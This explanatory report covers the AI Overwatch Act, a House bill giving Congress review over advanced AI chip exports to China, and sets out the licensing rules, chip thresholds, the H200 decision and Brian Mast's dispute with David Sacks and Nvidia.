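# Brian Mast against David Sacks and Nvidia: the dispute over the AI Overwatch Act

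## How chip exports to China are licensed, and how the quarrel began

The AI Overwatch Act is a bill in the US Congress that would give lawmakers a chance to block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as they have with large arms sales. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 19, 2025. Eleven days earlier, President Donald Trump had announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, could sell a powerful model, the H200, to approved customers in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed Mast's bill, and in January 2026 the disagreement became a public fight among Republicans.

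Until then, the executive branch had decided which chips could be sold to China. Congress writes the export laws, but the Commerce Department grants or refuses each license, and in 2025 the administration changed its position more than once on what China could buy.

### What the chips do and how regulators measure them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers need them for training and inference, as Khawam (2026) describes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. Training is the long, costly process of building a model from vast amounts of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer users.

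Developers train AI models on huge numbers of chips, linked together and run for long periods. The computing power behind a leading training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who firmly opposes the H200 sales. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI work therefore has to consider how many chips the rival gets as well as how good each one is.

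US rules measure the quality of a chip mainly by two numbers. One is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are easier to process, so without the multiplication a chip would look twice as powerful just because its maker quoted its speed for 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

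The other number is memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between the processor and its memory each second. Training needs both a high TPP and high bandwidth. McGuire notes that bandwidth often matters more for inference, so a chip with a low TPP can still be very useful for running models.

Two Nvidia chips recur throughout the dispute: the H20, which is for the Chinese market, and the H200. The bank MUFG, in *Chip Wars* (2025), puts the H20's total processing performance (TPP) at about 2,400 and the H200's at about 15,800, more than six times as much. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is more powerful still.

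### Who grants a license

AI chips are "dual-use" goods, with both civilian and military applications. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority to regulate exports of such goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a license for one depends on the reason for the control and the destination. The law also covers goods made abroad if they contain more than a minimal share of American content, which is important for Nvidia because its chips are made in Taiwan.

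BIS and other agencies then judge each application under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they reject the application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, and some lawyers regard this policy as effectively a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, the agencies start without the presumption. Moving a product from the first policy to the second can therefore open a market without any change to the law.

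The United States began restricting AI chips for China in October 2022, when it barred exports of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. A year later BIS replaced an earlier formula with TPP. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as part of an effort to stop buyers from evading the limits by using larger numbers of smaller chips. The new rule controlled all chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. For chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, control also depended on performance density, which relates processing power to chip size, Export Compliance Daily reported. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the limits.

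### From the H20 ban to the H200 sale

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA (2025) said in a securities filing that officials were concerned such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Even chips with a low TPP posed that risk, because fast connections allow many modest chips to work as one large machine. On April 14, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

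This license requirement worked as a ban in practice. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia at first expected $5.5 billion in charges. The company eventually recorded $4.5 billion in its quarterly results for unsold inventory and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July, after Huang met Trump, NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that the licenses would be granted. The next month the administration proposed an unusual condition, that the government take a 15 percent cut.

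On December 8, Trump went much further, writing on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the Commerce Department vetting the buyers. Boak (2025) noted in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* that the offer left out Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. A White House official confirmed in ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* that the government's share would now be 25 percent. Trump promised similar terms to Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel.

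Khawam sees these reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that security controls are not negotiable. That seems right, because in April the government treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell freely, and by December it was willing to allow sales of a chip with six times the processing power in exchange for a percentage of the revenue.

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

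BIS put the decision into law with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule it released on January 13 that took effect on January 15. The rule moves certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to its summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a product launched later to fit the limits would not qualify.

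The relaxed licensing policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped directly to China from a third country and to sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere in the world.

The exporter must also make a series of certifications, several of which protect American buyers. Sales to China must not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 percent of US sales of that chip. The detailed text measures this cap in total TPP and counts US sales from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. A chip that has sold well in the US for some time therefore starts with a large allowance. Khawam estimates that the total could reach nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly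 twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

Other certifications concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security, and pass on the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, which are its checks on the people who use its machines. Because a data center can rent out its chips over the internet, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, or who belong to companies headquartered there. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give military users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips, and may not give the weights of such models (the numbers that make up a trained system) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

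Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer and reaches BIS through the American seller. BIS has committed to routinely checking the relevant parts, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory confirms that the chips perform as the exporter described, but does not check where they go afterwards.

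The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, argued in the bureau's press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry.

### Where the 25 percent comes from

The government's 25 percent is an import tariff; the rule itself contains no fee. Trump imposed the tariff separately on January 14 in Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), gave the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips the tariff covers.

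The import tariff falls mostly on chips bound for China, so together with the licensing rule it works as a charge on exports. An H200 made in Taiwan can get case-by-case review only if it is tested in the United States and shipped to China from there. When the chip enters the United States, the importer owes 25 percent of its value. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry and public agencies, and these exemptions cover most domestic buyers. It also rules out "drawback," the refund that importers can often claim on goods they later ship abroad.

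It is unclear whether this is legal, and the Congressional Research Service found three grounds for doubt. ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with" an export license application. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. And the statute behind the tariff, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, which may not cover bringing chips into the country in order to tax them on the way out. Defenders can answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use, that a maker could avoid it by producing in the United States, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway on tariffs. As of March 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on what ECRA's ban on fees means.

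### The people, and the bill that failed first

Mast's interest comes partly from his position. His committee oversees export controls (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025), and under his bill it would be one of two committees notified of a proposed sale.

Sacks was a venture capitalist at Craft Ventures who raised money for Trump's campaign from technology donors before joining the government. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that as a "special government employee" he could serve at most 130 days a year. He did not have to sell his investments, but he had to stay out of matters that might affect them. He believed America was better off if Chinese AI ran on American chips than if China was pushed into building its own.

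Huang founded Nvidia and has the most obvious interest of the three. According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25 percent of the company's revenue before the controls began. Huang had also become close to Trump. Fortune (2025) reported that on December 3, 2025, he met behind closed doors with the president and with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee.

That week Congress was deciding on the GAIN AI Act, an earlier attempt to limit chip sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had filed it with the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which attracts such additions because it passes every year. The amendment would have required a chipmaker seeking a license for China or another country under a US arms embargo to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first.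 Baker Botts's *"America First" for AI Chips* describes this as a condition of the license application. The amendment gave Congress no say over individual sales. Supporters could present it as a simple "America first" measure, but Nvidia could barely meet American demand, so putting every American buyer first might have left very few chips for China.

By September 2025, Sacks was urging senators to remove the measure from the defense bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*. The administration argued that the measure would burden foreign buyers and push them toward other suppliers, especially Chinese ones. The Senate kept it and passed the bill 77 to 20 on October 9, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

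The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text. In November, White House officials pressed members of Congress to reject the measure, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia was also lobbying against it. On December 3, the day of Huang's meetings, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the measure out.

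Trump approved the H200 sales five days later. Members of Congress who wanted limits had now lost their bill and seen the administration loosen the controls within a single week, and Mast's answer was to seek a role for Congress in the licenses themselves. These are the main events up to the committee vote, with the political ones as Reuters and Khawam reported them:

- December 19, 2025: Mast introduces the AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875).
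- January 13, 2026: BIS releases its rule on the H200 and similar chips.
- January 14: Trump signs the proclamation that imposes the 25 percent tariff.
- January 15: The rule and the tariff take effect.
- Week of January 12: Mast argues for tight chip controls at a hearing on the AI race with China.
- Week of January 12: Conservative influencers attack the bill online, and Sacks reposts one attack with the comment "Correct."
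- January 20: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, likens the chip sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons.
- January 21: The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves the bill, 42 to 2.

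## What the AI Overwatch Act would do

The AI Overwatch Act would leave the Commerce Department in charge of export licenses but limit what it could approve for China. The department would have to notify Congress before licensing chips in the class of the H200, and Congress could then pass a measure to stop the sale. The department would have to refuse every license for more powerful chips, such as Blackwell. The bill would add these limits in a new section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

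When Mast introduced the bill in December 2025, it contained only the notice procedure. The House Foreign Affairs Committee added the ban on Blackwell sales when it adopted a rewritten text on January 21, 2026.

### How the bill changed in committee

The December text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), put all advanced data-center chips in one category, "covered" chips. Commerce could have licensed any of them for export to China, including Blackwell, if it gave Congress 30 days' notice and Congress did not block the license. BIS regulations already made a Blackwell license very unlikely, but BIS can change its own regulations, as it did for the H200 a few weeks later.

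Democrats on the committee wanted an outright ban. Gregory Meeks of New York, their senior member, had introduced a bill in December to prohibit sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, but the committee had not taken it up. As a compromise, Mast offered a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text, and the committee adopted it without objection, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The substitute created a category of "restricted" chips that Commerce could not license for China. Meeks welcomed it but said he would have preferred a ban on the H200 too. A news item republished by the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), also links the Democratic votes to this change.

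Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a nonbinding statement that selling the H200 to China endangers national security. Mast objected that the statement would "disregard" the security conditions the bill placed on such sales, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Democrats had secured the Blackwell ban, but H200 sales remained legally possible.

The substitute also changed the list of countries. The December text named China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The new text no longer named Venezuela, and it let the secretary of state add any country in BIS's group D:5, the countries under US arms embargoes. Axios reported in *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* that Mast said the administration had given technical help with this change.

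Under the bill, Congress reviews a license at the end of the process, when Commerce is ready to approve it. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present", suggested moving the review to the beginning so that it would not hold up production, but the committee did not make the change.

### Which chips fall into which category

The thresholds rely on total processing performance (TPP), performance density and bandwidth. A data-center chip is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

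- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two combined.

The category also includes products that BIS already classifies as advanced AI chips, along with close equivalents. It excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, which should exempt most gaming hardware.

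Khawam says the January text restricts chips more powerful than the H200. In June 2026, Mast offered a version of the bill with exact figures as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), restricts any covered chip that has a TPP of at least 21,000, or that has both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21.

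A chip can be misclassified because manufacturers tend to advertise the larger of two speeds. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the speed without sparsity as 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by the bit length gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Regulators must be using the speed without sparsity, because BIS names the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000, and the advertised speed would give 31,664.

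NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists two 8-bit speeds for a machine with eight Blackwell B200 chips. The lower is 36,000 trillion operations per second, or 4,500 trillion per chip, which Verda's *NVIDIA B300 vs B200* confirms is the speed without sparsity. Multiplying 4,500 by the bit length of 8 gives each chip a TPP of 36,000, well over the limit.

It is harder to tell whether the Act would cover the H20, because MUFG's rounded TPP of about 2,400 is right at one of the thresholds. Khawam thinks the chip probably falls below the processing limits but may still be covered because of its memory bandwidth. That seems likely, because the government gave memory and interconnect bandwidth as its reason for restricting the H20 in April 2025.

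| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions, without sparsity) | TPP | Category | Effect for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 300, implied by its TPP | about 2,400 | Probably covered | Notice to Congress |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Covered | Notice to Congress |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | Restricted | Mandatory refusal |

A separate rule for new products is meant to stop companies from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limits. Any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that meets any of the three processing tests for a covered chip counts as restricted, no matter how far its TPP falls below 21,000. A new chip with a TPP of 10,000 would therefore be banned from China, while the older and faster H200 could still go there with a license. Over time, the chips that China could buy would become more dated.

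The rule has a gap, though, because it does not use the bandwidth test. A company could build a chip with a TPP below 1,600 and very fast memory, and it would be covered but not restricted. Such a chip could still be useful for inference. Congress would receive notice of each sale, but Commerce would not have to refuse the sale, so the bill does not fully rule out another chip like the H20.

### One H200 license from start to finish

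Suppose Jade River Cloud, a fictional Shanghai company that rents out computing power, has ordered 20,000 H200s from Nvidia, and BIS has approved the sale under its January rule. Then, on March 1, the bill becomes law in the form Mast offered in June.

The license ends that day, and Nvidia has to stop shipping. The bill cancels every existing license for covered chips going to a country of concern, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one. It doesn't address chips that Jade River has already received.

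If Nvidia applied again during the bill's temporary freeze, BIS would have to reject the application within one business day. The freeze would last until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a government-wide plan for winning the AI race with China. The December version of the bill had a similar freeze tied to a "national security strategy".

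The strategy must cover some subjects that are awkward for the administration. It must estimate China's chip production and consider how capable Chinese AI would be if it relied only on domestic chips. It must also determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Sacks's case for selling chips depends partly on the answer. December's text assigned that judgment to the director of national intelligence, but by June the bill assigned it to the commerce secretary, working with other departments and in coordination with the director.

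The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration largely decides how long the freeze lasts. A president who wanted to resume sales could have officials write the strategy quickly. If it reaches Congress on June 1, the freeze ends on June 15, and BIS can then consider a new application from Nvidia.

The application still has to meet the conditions of the January rule, which the bill does not repeal. If BIS and the other reviewing agencies want to approve it, they must prepare a file for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The file contains the application, the proposed license, the number and specifications of the chips Jade River would receive, and the conditions of the sale.

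Commerce also has to certify several things about the sale, and supply the analysis behind each claim:

- There are "verifiable and enforceable" means of ensuring that Jade River has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. The US government must also have no information suggesting otherwise.
- The sale will not harm the American defense industry or reduce the supply of chips and major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, for American buyers.
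- It will not harm America's technological leadership or its lead over China in total installed computing power.
- It will not harm national security.

A cloud company would find the requirement on military and intelligence support especially hard to meet. Jade River may have thousands of customers, and a police department using its servers for surveillance could be enough to put its compliance in doubt. Chinese law can also compel companies to help the country's security services, and Commerce would have to explain how the license conditions deal with that.

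Finally, the file includes an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. The director of national intelligence can add an alternative assessment, so intelligence officials can tell Congress if they disagree.

Commerce sends the file on August 3. It would normally have to wait 30 days before issuing the license, but the wait is 60 days for files sent between July 10 and September 7, because Congress takes a long summer recess. Commerce therefore can't issue Jade River's license before October 2.

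During that time, opponents can introduce a joint resolution to block the sale. The resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The December text provided a faster Senate procedure for these resolutions and gave them priority on the House floor. The June text contains neither provision, but it does limit the licensing details a resolution may include to the chips' quantity and specifications and the buyer's identity.

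The summer extension also appears to contain a drafting error. The June text extends the notice Commerce must give Congress to 60 days, but a separate clause on blocking a license still refers to a resolution enacted within 30 days of the notice. If that clause is read literally, Congress would have to enact its resolution before September 2 to stop Jade River's license under it, even though Commerce could not issue the license until October. Congress could still pass another law to stop the sale, but the extra month would be much less useful than the drafters presumably intended.

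If Congress does nothing, Commerce may issue the license from October 2, though it does not have to. If it does, the chips undergo the laboratory test and are subject to the 25 percent tariff, like any other H200 shipment. If Jade River had ordered B200s, Commerce would have had to refuse the application, and the bill has no waiver that would let the president approve it anyway.

### Why "two-year ban" is misleading

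Axios described the Blackwell provision as a two-year ban. Meeks wrote that the ban would last "at least two years", as did Bloomberg Government in *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). This is closer to the text, which sets no expiry date for the ban.

The two-year period applies to the technical thresholds. Commerce may not change the definition of a covered or restricted chip until 24 months after it submits the AI strategy. The December text had set this period at 18 months, for covered chips only. After the 24 months, Commerce could raise the limits until the B200 no longer counted as restricted. Blackwell sales would still be controlled, because the B200 would remain a covered chip and each license would require notice to Congress.

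Changing the thresholds would require the agreement of a majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of agencies that reviews export licenses. Commerce would also have to update the strategy and consult the two congressional committees at least 30 days in advance. No change could be made if it would adversely affect national security. If officials took no action, the ban would continue.

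The 24 months start when the administration submits the strategy, which could be long after the bill becomes law. Khawam notes that the lock would take up most of Trump's second term. That term ends on January 20, 2029, so a strategy submitted after January 20, 2027, would keep the thresholds in place for the rest of it. The lock would also prevent Commerce from tightening the bill's definitions during that time, though BIS could still refuse licenses for covered chips at any time.

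### Easier exports for American cloud companies

The bill would restrict sales to China but relax some controls on American companies that build data centers elsewhere. Khawam points out that even shipments to close allies can require complicated licenses, which might encourage those countries to buy Chinese equipment. A "trusted United States person" would not need the usual license to send covered chips to most countries, as long as it or a subsidiary continued to own and control the chips. Khawam says companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle might qualify.

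Because the June text defines restricted chips as a type of covered chip, the exemption would also apply to Blackwell chips. Microsoft could send B200s to its own data center in an allied country without the usual license, but it could not sell them to a company in Beijing.

To qualify for the exemption, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. It would need measures against theft, smuggling and unauthorized remote access, and it would have to undergo annual audits or formally attest that it was following the rules. The June text adds customer checks and excludes every country in group D:5 from the exemption, whereas the December text excluded only the countries of concern.

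Commerce would have 90 days to consult the public and write the detailed standards, and companies would then have to apply for trusted status. The bill would, however, cancel Chinese licenses on the day it became law.

### Whether the bill codifies the H200 rule

After the January 21 vote, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), described the bill as codifying "important national security requirements" from the Commerce Department's H200 rule. That description is partly true, and it made the bill sound less like a challenge to Trump.

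The bill and the rule overlap. Both are meant to protect the supply of chips for American customers and keep exported chips away from China's military. The June text uses the same TPP limit as the rule, 21,000. The rule reserves its easier review for chips already on sale in January 2026, and the bill would similarly ban most data-center chips first marketed after January 1. The bill would also turn a strong presumption against Blackwell sales into a legal prohibition. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, likewise described the bill as codifying Trump's own ban on exporting the most capable chips.

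However, Mast's December text already contained the requirements on American supply and military use several weeks before BIS published the rule, so he cannot have taken them from the rule. The bill omits several of the rule's most specific conditions, including the cap on exports at 50 percent of US sales, testing by an American laboratory and the list of remote users. These would remain regulations, which BIS could drop without asking Congress.

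The bill is much stricter than the rule where the two overlap. The rule requires the exporter to confirm that its chips are not for military use. The bill would require the government to vouch for the buyer, including its past conduct and any indirect support for surveillance or intelligence work. Commerce would have trouble doing this for Tencent, which, as Khawam notes, the Defense Department has identified as a Chinese military company.

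The two also differ on how much computing power China may acquire. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Under the bill, a sale must not harm America's lead in installed computing power. Every H200 in a Chinese data center reduces that lead a little, and the bill does not specify how large an effect would count. A strict official could therefore refuse every application on this ground, while a more lenient one could decide that 20,000 chips make no real difference.

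The cancellation of existing licenses is the hardest part to reconcile with the committee's description, because it would apply even to an exporter that had met every condition of the January rule. If Mast had only wanted to write those conditions into law, he could have let such licenses stand. The clause was in the December text, before the rule existed, but the committee kept it on January 21, six days after the rule took effect.

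The bill would therefore codify the administration's policy on Blackwell and some of its safeguards for the H200, but undo the H200 approvals. Mast's reply to Sacks on X was consistent with this. He presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits on the most advanced chips, but added that his own advice to the president was not to sell the H200 to China.

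## Mast's case for congressional review

Mast, who spent more than 12 years in the US Army and served as a bomb disposal expert in Afghanistan, makes his case largely by comparing chips with weapons. He argues that advanced AI chips give a military advantage to whoever has them, and that the Chinese companies trying to buy them work for China's armed forces. Congress already reviews arms sales because they can shift the military balance, so he thinks it should review sales of these chips too.

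### Why he treats chips as weapons

In a February 2026 speech, reported in the Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort* (2026), Mast said Congress would normally have no business telling chip companies where to sell. He had told his committee much the same in January, when Roll Call quoted him as saying that Huang could sell anybody as many chips as he wanted if they were only for Xbox games. Mast makes an exception because of what AI does in war, so the rest of his argument depends on that claim.

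Mast's main example is the war in Ukraine, where attack drones coordinate with one another, sometimes without human control. He compared them to killer bees, which are dangerous as a swarm rather than individually. He also described analysts using AI to identify targets, translate audio as they hear it, and work out where an enemy's tanks will need to refuel. He warned that an adversary could use the same methods to find gaps in American missile defenses.

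Some of these examples relate to the bill more directly than others. The bill covers only data-center chips, not the small processors on drones. An H200 matters to a drone swarm mainly because engineers can use it to train the drones' software. Mast did not estimate how much military capability a given number of H200s would add.

He argues instead that any lead in AI tends to grow because AI helps developers build better AI. "The further you get ahead, the further you get ahead," he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). At a June event, transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Securing America’s AI Advantage* (2026), he gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security holes in software. He said that having such a model even six days before China would matter, because Americans could use the time to fix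 the holes, whereas China could exploit them if it had the model first.

Mast also answers the argument that sales to China pay for American research. He said that selling F-35 fighters to China would also bring Lockheed Martin more revenue for research, but the United States does not do it. He accepts that Nvidia could go into China and beat Huawei, its main Chinese rival, but argues that the United States would still lose because China would have the computing power it needs. This is probably his best argument, because he can make it without denying that Nvidia is successful or that the sales would be profitable.

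### Who would buy the chips

At the hearing, Mast named the AI developer DeepSeek and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent as contractors for the Chinese Communist Party and its military. He conceded that not every chip sale is a military sale, but said that many are. A week later, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, he said it would keep the chips "out of the hands of Chinese commie spies," according to the committee.

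By June Mast had dropped the concession. He compared China's AI chips to a water supply that serves both civilians and soldiers, and said he assumes that anything sold there for civilian use also goes to the military. He was referring to "military-civil fusion," China's policy of having its civilian and defense sectors share technology.

The Pentagon has designated Tencent a Chinese military company, which gives this claim some support but does not show how much of Tencent's computing power the military uses. The water comparison also creates a problem for Mast's bill. If every chip in China serves the military, Commerce could never truthfully make the certification about military use that the bill requires, and Congress would have nothing to review.

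### The precedent of arms sales

As chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Mast reviews proposed foreign sales of fighter jets, their engines and electronics, and the missiles they carry. Congress has had this role since 1976 under the Arms Export Control Act. Mast relied on that precedent when he introduced the bill in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). Axios reported that at the committee vote he asked why lawmakers would not want to know what "the AI arms dealers" planned to sell to adversaries.

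The precedent shows that Congress can review sensitive exports without running the export system itself, but it fits China less well. Mast says he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank. The United States has an arms embargo on China, so Congress does not review such sales one by one. Taken literally, his comparison supports banning the chips rather than reviewing each sale.

At the June event, Mast said he preferred review because the technology and America's relations with other countries change from day to day. A rule that simply forbids something can do damage, he said, while the arms-sales process leaves room for judgment. This is a reasonable defense of the notice procedure he wrote in December, but it is harder to reconcile with the Blackwell ban he accepted in January, which has no waiver.

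### The hearing of January 14

Mast's committee held a hearing on the AI race with China on January 14, the day after the Commerce Department released its H200 rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), named after the hearing, lists three witnesses: Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term; Jon Finer, who held a similar post under President Joe Biden; and Oren Cass, chief economist of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group. All three wanted tight controls. Nobody from Nvidia or the administration testified, so the hearing let Mast's side present its case but did little to test it.

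In his testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) asked the committee to imagine a debate over selling China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet, or a prototype of the F-47, the next American fighter, to take apart and copy. He said members would laugh at the idea, but that selling Nvidia's H200 chips was a step toward the same result because AI would help China in nearly every military field.

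Pottinger then attacked three beliefs that he thought had misled the administration:

- **China's chipmakers have almost caught up.** Pottinger answered with statements by Chinese AI executives who said their shortage of computing power was severe and perhaps getting worse.
- **American chips would make China dependent on them.** He quoted a Chinese industry official who said that the purpose of importing technology is to catch up.
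- **The United States has already lost.** He called this defeatism, since American companies still design the best chips.

Pottinger said that if China wants to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and still come second, the United States should let it. He compared this with the 1980s, when American research on missile defense unsettled the Soviet Union.

Pottinger wanted Congress to go further than Mast's bill by reversing the H200 decision and making it hard to repeat. He said Commerce officials had made "a valiant effort" with their conditions on the sales, but that it was not nearly enough. He avoided blaming Trump, who he thought wanted to win the AI race but might not know how much the decision would hurt that goal. He also suggested that members speak to the president directly.

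Cass was more concerned with who made the decision. He opened by reading from the White House's own 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. He said business executives seemed to have changed that policy since then. They had every right to lobby, he said, but under the Constitution the people's representatives set national policy. He argued that Mast's bill would help because it would make officials explain a license and answer for it.

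Cass also argued that the industry gives contradictory reasons for selling to China. Its advocates sometimes say American technology can become permanently dominant there, and sometimes say China is catching up so fast that American companies should profit while they can. But the two arguments may come from different people, who would not be contradicting themselves.

Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, warned against bargaining away chip controls in trade talks. The Biden administration had refused to negotiate over them. Chinese officials had gradually moved the controls to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan, and Finer took this as a sign that the controls were working. He also thought controls were strongest when Congress and the president reinforced each other, which is a more cooperative role for Congress than having the power to block the president's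 sales.

### His reply to the charge of disloyalty

The day after the hearing, Sacks endorsed an attack on the bill, and the dispute turned to Mast's loyalty. An unnamed White House ally told Axios (2026) that Mast seemed to be trying out to be "Huawei's Employee of the Month." The ally asked why Mast would take foreign policy away from Trump and give it to whichever party controlled Congress.

Mast replied that his job was "not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang, and that he would give the president the soundest advice he could. He also told Axios that Huawei's chips were inferior and that he was the one standing up to China. He expected the industry to try to intimidate him, and he answered some of the online attacks directly.

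In his reply, Mast distinguishes between Trump and his advisers, as Pottinger had done. He often quotes the president's officials to make the same point. In his February speech he cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, would be no use if Chinese AI could get around it. He also cited Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, on how much AI will change war. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican on the committee, said at the vote that the bill carried out Trump's own plan.

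These quotations show that the administration shares Mast's view of how important AI is, but not that it wants Congress to review its licenses. Trump himself had announced the H200 sales. Mast has a stronger argument when he says that a committee chairman owes the president honest advice, even if it is unwelcome.

### Allies who want review and allies who want a ban

Several senior Republicans sponsored the bill with Mast, but they did not all describe the same policy. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, spoke of a balance in which American AI would help the economy and US allies without helping China's military. After the committee vote, he added in the Select Committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) that Congress has a responsibility to ensure this. Young Kim of California, who chairs the subcommittee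 on East Asia, supported the bill as an added layer of oversight.

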